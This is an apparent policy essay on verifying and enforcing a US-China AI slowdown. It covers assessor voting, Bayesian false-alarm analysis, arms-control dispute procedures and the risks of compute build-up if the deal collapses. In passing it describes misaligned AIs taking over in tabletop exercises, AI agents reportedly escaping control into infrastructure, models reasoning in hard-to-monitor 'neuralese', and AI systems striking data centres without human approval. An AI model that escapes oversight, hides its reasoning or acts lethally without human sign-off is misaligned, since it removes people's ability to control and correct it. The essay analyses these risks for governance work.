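| Rule | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems blocked |
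|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of three must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Letting any assessor block a system makes dangerous approvals rare, but it would also block more than a quarter of safe systems. With five assessors, that share would rise to 41 percent. Companies would complain about the delays, and governments might respond by weakening the assessors. A reasonable compromise would be to let any assessor block the most capable systems and to require two objections to block the rest.

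The figures are too optimistic if the assessors make the same mistakes. If a tenth of dangerous systems had a flaw that current methods could not detect, at least a tenth would pass however many assessors checked them. Assessors should therefore use different methods and have different funders. They should also come from different countries, though few organisations are qualified.

Monitoring equipment should also come from more than one supplier. For decades many governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned since 1970. The agencies used rigged machines to read customers' messages. A supplier can also cause harm by accident, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024 when a faulty update to its security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If every data centre under a slowdown used the same monitor,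 one bad update could leave both governments unable to check any of them. Using two kinds of monitor would cost more, and someone would have to investigate whenever they gave conflicting readings.

Publishing research would reduce the need to trust any assessor. Kokotajlo says a company or government could corrupt auditors with private access, and that these auditors might do a worse job because they could not discuss what they saw with outsiders. With public research, regulators could learn from arguments among outside experts. Because publication would also help covert projects, the case is strongest for publishing safety tests and the values developers train into models.

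Legislators could ask regulators why they had approved a system and whether they had ignored objections. They would need their own technical advisers to do this well. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide such advice, but stopped funding it in 1995. The National People's Congress is not independent of China's leaders, so foreign inspectors and published research would matter more in China.

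Staff at companies and agencies need a safe way to object before a decision becomes final. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could damage the seals. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice against launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

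*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal ways to dissent, protected channels for urgent warnings and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The project would have to report at regular intervals, when it reached set levels of compute, and when it found a worrying capability. A board of technical experts with binding authority would oversee it. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after its board fired him suggests that such a board would also need the support of a government or the staff.

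The same proposal would let either technical staff or leaders trigger an emergency pause, while development could continue past certain stages only after an affirmative safety case. A slowdown agreement could apply this more widely by making systems easier to stop than to restart. One assessor could halt a training run for two weeks, but several would have to agree to extend the halt or raise the capability limit. False alarms would then delay development by days instead of months. An assessor could still abuse the power by ordering one halt after another, so the agreement would have to limit how often an assessor could use it without a second assessor's support.

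## Disputes, false alarms and enforcement

In January 1961, governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that detection would deter nobody unless the response left the violator worse off than if it had complied. An AI slowdown has the same problem. The evidence will also often be ambiguous, so a government could respond to a violation that never happened.

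### Why violations go unanswered

In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered four consequences of getting caught: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and military measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, he expected little from world opinion because memories are short. The injured government might also hold back if its long-term policies seemed more important than answering a violation it could no longer undo. Restoring the old balance would be a weak deterrent because, in Iklé's words, it meant "heads you lose, tails we're even": a country that cheated would gain if it wasn't caught and otherwise be no worse off than before the agreement. He wanted the injured side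 to threaten to go beyond restoring the balance, and to accept the higher military spending and more dangerous competition that would follow.

Restoration deters cheating more effectively under Gan's payoffs, because a race leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it had under mutual restraint. But an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, so a government still gains by cheating unless the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response is at least 32 percent. If inspectors would catch 80 percent of breakouts in time, the other government must respond to at least 40 percent of those they catch, and if inspectors would catch only 40 percent, it must respond to at least 80 percent.

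A government could easily fall short of that. Suppose inspectors find a Chinese company running a forbidden training job on 20,000 chips. An American president who restarted training in response would unsettle the markets, endanger the trade truce and admit that the deal had failed. He might instead keep asking for explanations while the job continued. A Chinese leader who caught an American company violating the deal would have similar reasons to wait.

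Some violations deserve only a mild response. Roberts explains that American officials in the Cold War distinguished cheating that changed the military balance from cheating that only showed bad faith. A slowdown needs the same distinction, or a late chip report would count as much as a secret training run. Negotiators could measure a violation by how many months closer it brings the violator to a breakout. Without such a measure, the debate tends to get stuck on legal details. Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on the SALT missile talks, complained that the debate over Soviet violations had been reduced to legal trivia and had lost sight of the state of American forces.

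### How likely an alarm is to be real

A false alarm could also end the slowdown. For example, a cooling system might break down and force an operator to move jobs between buildings in a hurry, producing power readings that look like a hidden training run. Some of the records might be missing. If a newspaper learns of the incident, the other government might restart its own programme to avoid looking weak.

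Most alarms could be false even if monitors rarely raise one against an honest country. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the other side is cheating in any review period, and that monitors raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if it is cheating and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. In 2,000 reviews, the other side would, on average, be cheating in 100 and honest in 1,900. The monitors would raise 80 true alarms and 95 false ones, so a single alarm would have only about a 46 percent chance of being real.

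A second, independent channel would also raise an alarm in 64 of the 80 true cases but only about 5 of the 95 false ones, so a second alarm would raise the probability to about 93 percent. If the second channel raised no alarm, the probability would fall to 15 percent, still three times the starting figure.

Channels that share a weakness provide much weaker confirmation of each other's alarms. Suppose both monitors depend on the same power supply, so that a fault that sets off one has a 50 percent chance of setting off the other. The second monitor would then also go off in about 48 of the 95 false alarms, and an alarm from both would have only a 57 percent chance of being real. If the second monitor only repeated the first, that chance would stay at 46 percent.

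American intelligence made this mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nearly 100 reports on Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. In an AI dispute, a power reading, a satellite image and a whistleblower's account would be fairly independent evidence, but three power meters from one manufacturer could all share the same fault.

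The two governments could also interpret the same alarm differently. An official who starts with a 1 percent suspicion would put the chance of cheating at 14 percent after one alarm, while one who starts at 30 percent would put it at 87 percent. Neither has made an error, and repeating the evidence won't make them agree. They need new evidence, preferably from a source they agreed to trust before the dispute.

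How sure should a government be before it restarts? In Gan's example, if the rival is cheating, restarting raises the compliant country's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. If the rival is innocent, restarting throws away a working agreement and lowers the payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. With p as the probability of cheating, restarting makes sense only if

p × 0.4 > (1 − p) × 1.5,

which means p must exceed about 79 percent. One alarm in the invented example falls well short of that, and two independent alarms exceed it. A government that feared defeat more than Gan assumes would act on less.

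Requiring two independent alarms before acting would catch only 64 percent of real violations, compared with 80 percent for a single alarm. But acting on single alarms would be unworkable over time, because monthly reviews of two honest countries would have a 71 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two alarms cuts that chance to about 6 percent.

### Plan A's missing procedure

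Plan A describes in detail how each government would see what the other's chips are doing, and how each could destroy the other's newer data centres. The LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* calls this half a deal, because the plan includes almost nothing on how the two governments would settle a disagreement without destroying data centres. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, the American president phones Xi, and the two leaders bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

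The critic objects that an agreement should leave the parties less to fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to let a weaker country win a case that it would lose in a contest of strength. The critic asks whether the plan is to have repeated standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis. A government about to put a growing part of its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know what happens before anyone destroys anything, and without an answer the two countries might not sign.

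The critic also doubts that the threat of destruction would work as it does with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. A dangerous advance in AI would be harder to confirm, because experts prone to disagreement would have to reach a consensus that it had happened. Governments that understood this might expect the weapon to be used for some other purpose. For example, China might trigger it if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

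A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and believed they had chosen well. The author argued that even if governments improvised case by case, research transparency and the mutual threat would significantly improve on the present, and offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one that worked.

The reply is persuasive as a comparison with today, when neither government can see much of what the other's laboratories do, but it doesn't answer the critic's repeated point about signing. But a formal procedure protects less than the critic's example implies. The WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. No court could force Washington or Beijing to accept a ruling on AI either. A procedure can still give them time, an agreed set of facts and a way to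 back down, which two leaders arguing by telephone would lack.

### Private talks and public accusations

The 1972 agreements on strategic missiles created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials discussed compliance questions. They met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept their proceedings private unless both sides agreed otherwise.

The commission resolved several suspicions in its first years. American satellites had photographed new silos at Soviet missile bases, and the United States suspected they could hold extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts, and later evidence supported this. The Soviet side objected to shelters that hid work on American missile silos from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers.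 It agreed not to begin sea trials of any more submarines carrying the replacement missiles until it had finished, which it did within months.

Privacy made these settlements easier, since neither side had to concede anything in front of its public. But the commission could only discuss disputes. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the borders where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They did not admit that it violated the treaty until October 1989, after six years of argument in the commission and in public.

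The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had a similar body called the Special Verification Commission. The Obama administration raised a suspected Russian violation with Moscow in 2013 and announced it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations, including launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania. American officials did not publicly name the missile they suspected, the 9M729, until late 2017. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States could not demand to inspect the missile.

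In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. The United States gave notice in February that it would withdraw from the treaty, and left in August. Another reason for leaving was that the treaty did not limit China's missiles. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

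Both serious disputes lasted about six years, far longer than the 12-month response window in Gan's example. A commission that met twice a year would be too slow in an emergency. A commission for AI would need technical staff in daily contact and the right to send inspectors to a disputed site. It could keep its discussions private for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and then publish a summary, because legislators would otherwise suspect it of hiding violations.

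### A graded response

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the procedure that Plan A lacks. A government with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. If the first government isn't satisfied with the answer, it can take the matter to the agreement's Executive Council and request a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend that members act to disable the project.

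These deadlines are meant to be short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force. But a challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so the accused government could block an inspection of its own site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The draft also suggests an appeal to the UN Security Council before any use of force, but both countries have a veto there.

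Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they want the steps of escalation clearly communicated in advance. The table below sets out one possible escalation ladder for a slowdown. The deadlines for answering a query and admitting inspectors come from the MIRI draft, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | How fast | Evidence |
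|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Technical staff of either government | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | One unexplained alarm |
| Inspection on demand | The government that asked, unless a neutral panel votes to stop it | Access in 24 hours, findings in 2 weeks | One alarm and an unsatisfactory answer |
| Suspension of stated activities | The joint technical staff; automatic if the host refuses an inspection | 48 hours, for up to 30 days at a time | Two independent alarms, or a refusal |
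| Matched restart | The head of government, with a second named official | 2 weeks' notice | About 80 percent confidence that the breach is real and significant |
| Sanctions | Each government, with the chip-supplying countries | Weeks | A case that third countries can examine |
| Termination | The head of government, under the exit clause | The treaty's notice period | A serious breach that continues after the earlier steps |

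Inspectors would have to settle most alarms through queries rather than visits. If they reviewed 100 sites every month with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, honest operators would set off about 60 alarms a year. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, too few to follow up every alarm. Technical staff who knew the sites could clear up many anomalies by checking a maintenance log or repeating a measurement.

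An inspection can keep a false alarm from ending an agreement. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, in breach of the Agreed Framework. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, largely empty tunnels, and the agreement survived several more years. But the inspectors got in only after months of bargaining, during which North Korea demanded $300 million for access. An AI agreement should fix the terms of access in advance, because a similar delay could give a covert project more time.

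Refusing an inspection is also evidence of cheating, though honest governments sometimes refuse inspections to protect military secrets. In the invented example, if cheating governments refused 80 percent of inspections and honest ones refused 10 percent, a refusal after a single alarm would raise the probability of cheating from 46 to 87 percent.

Suspension should apply to activities that the treaty lists beforehand, such as training at the suspected site or the delivery of new chips to its owner. The Soviet promise about submarine trials in 1976 worked this way. It put pressure on the side that was behind schedule and was easy to reverse once that side had finished the work. A wrongly accused company would lose up to a month of training, so the treaty could provide for compensating it.

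A matched restart lets the injured country do up to as much forbidden work as inspectors believe the violator has done. If they find a run on 20,000 chips, the other side may use 20,000 for its own. This preserves the balance without immediately ending the agreement, provided the injured government is credibly willing to restart. But the two sides may disagree about the size of the violation, and both would be closer to the systems they had agreed to delay. The response also does not punish the violator, which is Iklé's objection to restoration.

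Sanctions can punish violations, but the United States and China would need help from the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and those countries would have to believe the evidence. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, failed to prove it, and lost credibility with friendly governments. He also says that allies may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to help punish a violator. A neutral laboratory that could examine secret evidence and publish only its conclusion would make it harder for allies to use that excuse, but it would need access to material that intelligence agencies are very reluctant to share.

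Sanctions can work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, credited them with helping move its leaders towards the decisions Washington wanted. But sanctions act slowly, so they suit a violator whose project is still years from success.

A cheat can exploit the time the ladder takes. The deadlines in the table add up to about five weeks from the first query to a matched restart, plus any time spent deciding. In Gan's model, the agreement loses about four months for each month's delay in restarting. The dispute should therefore move to the next step automatically if a deadline passes with no answer or an evasive one. A government with overwhelming evidence, such as a confession or a captured model, should be able to skip steps, but it would then have to publish its reasons, as the MIRI draft requires when a government takes forcible action.

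This procedure is for disputes about facts. In the continual learning case, everybody knows what the Chinese company did, but the governments disagree about whether the rules should allow it. The agreement needs a default for disputes of this kind. It could suspend a new technique in both countries for 90 days while a joint panel studies it, then permit it at small scale unless both governments agree on something else. A cautious government would dislike permitting the technique by default and an ambitious one would resent the wait, but both would know from the start what would happen if they couldn't agree.

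### What the 2026 incident channel could do

The nearest thing to such a procedure in practice is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September to create. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes it as a way to send rapid warnings of serious AI incidents, and reports that it was still a plan when Bessent spoke on 10 November. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff the channel on each side.

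The channel would be most useful for accidents. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers what would happen if AI agents slipped out of control, as OpenAI's did in July, and got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. A quick message naming the company, the time and the systems involved would help, because the other side could check those details against its own records. Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

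Under a slowdown, the same line could carry the first query about a suspicious reading, as well as advance warnings, such as a notice that a site will be without monitors during repairs. It would be much less useful for settling an accusation. An honest government and a cheating one would both deny a violation, so a denial alone is no evidence either way. The line also gives nobody the right to visit a site, question staff or rule on what happened.

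The other side also has to answer the hotline. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Leaders may avoid calls in a crisis because they don't yet know what happened or don't want to seem eager. Technical staff who already speak every week would have less reason to refuse, and could use the line for routine tests and minor incidents before a serious one.

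Governments can share only what they know, and companies would be the first to know about most incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord doesn't require companies to tell regulators either. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting arrangements, but it is not a regulator. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. In China, several agencies share oversight of companies. Either government might therefore first hear of an incident at one of its own companies from the other government, and have no information to give in reply.

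Both countries could require companies to report serious incidents within a day or two, which would be worth doing even without a slowdown. If a deal followed, negotiators would have to decide whether the reports could count as evidence of a violation. Companies would hide accidents if every report led to penalties, but full immunity would let a company that cheated describe a forbidden run as an accident just before inspectors found it. The agreement could protect reports that arrived before anyone asked about the incident, provided the company stopped the work and let inspectors see the records.

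## What happens if the deal collapses after years of compute growth

If the slowdown ended after several years, the United States and China would resume the race with far more chips than they had when it began. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, compares these chips, and algorithms developers had found but could not use, to dry tinder. They would do little harm while the deal lasted, but they could make a later race much faster than if there had been no deal. Plan A would let each country destroy the other's newer data centres, but this works only if a government would do so at enormous cost to its own economy.

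### How the danger builds up

Suppose the world's compute doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's main example. It then grows fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of g, the explosion therefore speeds up by a factor of

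5^(log₁₀ g), or about g^0.7.

With sixteen times the compute, an intelligence explosion runs about seven times as fast, so it takes about seven and a half weeks instead of a year.

Plan A allows a longer build-up, with compute growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Forethought calculates that compute would increase roughly a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table shows how long an explosion that would take a year without this growth would last after a collapse, using both the AI Futures Project's estimate and Gan's more cautious rule that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research.

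| When the deal collapses | Growth in compute | Length by the AI Futures Project's estimate | Length by Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years of doubling every six months | 16× | 7.5 weeks | 3 months |
| Plan A, start of 2033 | 100× | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Plan A, 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4 days |

The 2040 figures are too extreme to take literally, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available, and a year of research includes many of them. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a milder example, in which countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Even a month would leave very little time to notice that a new system was unsafe and respond.

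Unused algorithms would also speed up AI progress, because a developer that broke the deal could immediately apply every published method that governments had prohibited.

The race would also have more entrants. In Plan A's figures, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent. After ten-thousandfold growth, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's compute would have as much as the whole world had in 2030, and it could read the leading companies' published research. Governments would have many more projects to watch, and the response window, which shrinks as compute grows, might last only days. A government that suspected someone else was about to start racing would be tempted to start first.

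Forethought also worries that China would have a better chance of winning a race after Plan A than a race today, because it would have more compute and equal access to algorithms. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, though it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. Beijing would presumably see its better chance of winning as a reason to sign.

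### When the added danger matters

How much harm a collapse would do depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion already has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times as fast can't raise the risk much. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, with a 10 percent risk of extinction, the chips added during the deal could cause a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

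Let q be the chance that the deal collapses, c the risk of catastrophe after a collapse, s the risk if the deal holds and d the risk with no deal. The deal makes the world more dangerous if

q × c + (1 − q) × s > d.

Suppose, for illustration, that the deal has an even chance of collapsing and carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it holds. If the risk without a deal is 99 percent, the deal cuts it to 52.5 percent, even if a collapse is certain to end in catastrophe. If the risk without a deal is 10 percent, the deal raises it whenever a collapse carries a risk above 15 percent. With a collapse risk of 40 percent, for example, the overall risk would be 22.5 percent, more than double the risk without a deal.

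The value of c also depends on what researchers learn about alignment during the slowdown. If they learn enough, a fast race in 2035 could be safer than a slower one in 2029. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises that begin with the two countries interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in roughly two of them, the players restricted compute heavily but couldn't see what developers used it for. Few people could work with advanced systems, and alignment research made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. These are games, so they mostly reflect what the players already believed, but they illustrate how a deal could keep the stock of chips small without the extra time leading to much progress on alignment.

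### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

The AI Futures Project wants a collapse to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal. The arrangement therefore covers only data centres built after signing. Each country also keeps some compute that the other side can't destroy, about as much as it had before the deal. Forethought calls this "cold storage". As AI takes over manufacturing, the arrangement also has to cover new chip factories and robots, because a country with billions of robots could quickly rebuild its data centres. Plan A confines the factories and robots to special economic zones where the rival can destroy them.

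In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its in Canada. The pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the scenario's reasoning that these are the host countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. Kokotajlo says other countries would also work if these two refused. He wants the data centres abroad because a Chinese missile strike on one outside Washington could easily start a world war, while seizing one in Mongolia would be less likely to.

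Each country could disable the other's chips in two ways. American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's chips by stopping its messages. If that failed, that country could send troops to seize the buildings that house the chips, and the owner would then probably destroy them to prevent their capture.

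Kokotajlo describes three situations that could lead a government to do this. Its rival might start an intelligence explosion and ignore demands to stop, or it might no longer let others see what its data centres were doing. An unrelated conflict, such as a war over Taiwan, might also end the deal. In each case the government would have to decide that milder responses had failed, knowing that the other side would probably retaliate in kind.

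If everything worked, the two countries and their partners would lose about 99 percent of the world's compute if the deal collapsed in 2033, or 99.99 percent if it collapsed in 2040. Because the hardware in cold storage is divided according to the old shares, a collapse in 2040 would raise the American advantage in compute over China from less than two to one to ten to one. Published algorithms would survive, as would any model the violator had copied to a safe place. A new race would therefore start with the old hardware but better software, and would still be faster than the race the deal had stopped.

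### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a related form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argue that if any state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, whether or not they had signed an agreement. A rival could hack a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. To keep this threat stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of the work to avoid misjudging it.

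Sabotage needs no willing host countries or chips that can be switched off from abroad, and it could begin before a slowdown and continue after one collapsed. But the attacker would have to reach a target that the owner was trying to protect, probably on the owner's home territory. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, took years to prepare and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran soon replaced the machines and later installed many more.

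The threat of sabotage has the same problem with accumulated compute, because it doesn't limit how many chips countries build. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, a rival has months to find a weakness in the project, but if it takes two weeks, the rival must have prepared the attack beforehand, and those preparations could look like a threat.

The two forms of deterrence could complement each other. A government unwilling to destroy a large part of both economies might still sabotage the single project that alarmed it. The agreement would have to specify whether it permits such sabotage, because otherwise the damaged country might respond by shutting everything down.

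### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* doubts the threat because the start of an intelligence explosion would be harder to confirm than a missile launch. Forethought adds that after years of compute growth, even a few days' delay might be too long. The violator could finish first, or copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. It could also disable the off switches in advance and fly in troops to defend the sites. Keeping the owner's forces out of the host country and its surroundings would make this harder.

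A violator might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to find flaws in the monitoring. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but concedes this would be tricky because people trying to strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same flaws.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish logs of their research activity in real time. Rival companies and governments could all read them, so someone would notice dangerous work about as quickly as possible, and much sooner than auditors who visit monthly. The logs wouldn't help if the violator falsified them.

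Forethought is more worried that a government would see the violation and do nothing. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but in Plan A it would discourage a government from punishing a violator. If the United States started an intelligence explosion, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the American data centres wouldn't help China win either, because the United States would be left with ten times as much compute as China.

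China would choose destruction only if the drop in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the value of everything at stake, exceeded the economic loss. If the loss were 30 percent of that value, destruction would have to lower the chance of disaster by more than 30 percentage points. The loss would also grow every year. In Plan A's scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. After five years at that rate, the economy would be nearly 22 times as large. If most of the growth came from new data centres, factories and robots, destroying them could eliminate up to 95 percent of output. The threat would therefore be least believable in the late 2030s, when the accumulated compute was most dangerous.

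Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and told 80,000 Hours that he wants it to be, so that governments use the power only to prevent something worse. In his account of how it might fail, a new American president who strongly favours AI takes office after several years of real progress on alignment, and American companies announce they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine, so they don't destroy their economies over a risk that may never materialise. The United States calls their bluff and goes ahead.

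He thinks even this would be a massive improvement on the present, because people would have had years to study the systems and criticise the safety arguments. That is persuasive if the other governments have judged the risk correctly. If they have misjudged it, they will have much less time to discover the mistake because of the accumulated compute.

To get around governments' reluctance to strike, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the report was false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An automatic system relying only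 on its sensors would have acted on the warning.

The opposite danger is that a government would use its power for the wrong reason. The critique of *AI 2040* gives the example of a China that depends less on AI and so loses less from mutual destruction. Suppose the American economy has a size of 150 and China's 100. If the United States lost 60 percent and China lost 20 percent, China would be ahead by 80 to 60. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about overtaking the United States might accept that, although the United States would still own most of the remaining chips. An American president might also be tempted, because destruction would restore the American lead in compute.

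Kokotajlo's general answer to misuse is that a country would have too much to lose to destroy its rival's compute over something like a tariff. That would do less to prevent smaller threats. During a trade dispute, a government could withhold its coded messages from a few data centres for a day and blame a technical fault. In January 2009 Russia cut off gas to Ukraine in a quarrel over prices and debts, and parts of Europe went without Russian gas for about two weeks. Engineers could make small threats harder by designing the system to shut down either all of a country's new chips or none of them. But then a government that needed to stop one dangerous project would have to shut down all of those chips.

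The consequences are also a weak deterrent to an unstable leader, who may ignore them, and requiring a second official's approval would delay justified orders as well as reckless ones. If an intelligence explosion might last only two weeks, the two governments would have to practise the procedure until they could complete it within hours.

More countries would complicate this. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within America's reach and others within China's. Forethought notes that the United States could then no longer disable all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to help. If China and Europe broke the deal together, the United States couldn't stop them. The host countries would also have power, because they could seize the data centres. Kokotajlo expects this to attract countries like Mongolia. Friedman objects that Plan A treats the hosts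 as convenient geography instead of sovereign states, and doubts that making data centres deliberately vulnerable would make the deal more stable.

### Ways to leave less compute behind

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, sets three conditions for building more data centres, all of which must be met, according to hardlyworking1. Fast growth must have large benefits, such as staying ahead of covert projects, and both verification and compute destruction must be reliable. The table compares ways negotiators could restrict the build-up, assuming the deal collapses after three years unless noted.

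| Option | Compute available for a new race | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, if nobody destroys the data centres | About 100 times the starting stock | A very fast race |
| Slower construction, with the stock doubling each year | 8 times | Less compute for customers and safety work |
| A cap at the starting stock | The same as at the start | Better software can leak and is hard to withdraw |
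| A dismantled supply chain | Less than at the start | A large economic loss, and hidden chips matter more |
| A one-year pause at Plan A's growth rate | About 5 times, after one year | Little time for alignment research |
| A restart on an agreed schedule | The full stock, with limits on its use | Both sides must keep cooperating during the restart |

Building compute more slowly would lengthen a later intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that if compute had grown to eight times its starting level, an explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about 12 weeks, compared with two weeks after Plan A's build-up. After a one-year pause with compute growing at Plan A's rate, it would take about four months.

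Forethought leans towards a cap on chips, with software improving slowly under supervision. If the deal collapsed, the countries would have to build new data centres before they could race at full speed, which would take even the fastest builders months. But better software may be riskier than more hardware. Developers short of compute may have to give up large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read, and turn to more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't easily interpret.

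Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but gives several reasons for preferring Plan A. Governments can destroy chips, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI may also break existing alignment methods, while larger versions of familiar systems are only slightly riskier. Extra compute would also help developers use safe methods, which might need ten times as much compute as unsafe ones. If the stock of compute grew fivefold a year, developers could make up the difference in less than a year and a half, but under a fixed cap they would have to make do with a tenth of their former capacity.

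Forethought replies that a cap is easier to reverse. If software progress proved too dangerous, the two governments could permit more data centres, although building them would take a while. If they allowed the data centres first and then found that they could not reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade owners to give up hugely valuable property. Neither Forethought nor Kokotajlo is sure which approach is safer, so the cap's reversibility is a good reason to start with it. Forethought would try to limit leaks by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on particular hardware.

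The AI Futures Project's Plan S would stop almost all frontier development. In the version its authors prefer, developers stop making frontier AI more capable, governments spend several years planning a safe way forward, and then work resumes. The authors expect that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. They would favour it over Plan A if they thought the deal was stable and that building more capable systems early would not help much with safety. Kokotajlo says he might change his mind if he saw evidence that such deals could last for decades.

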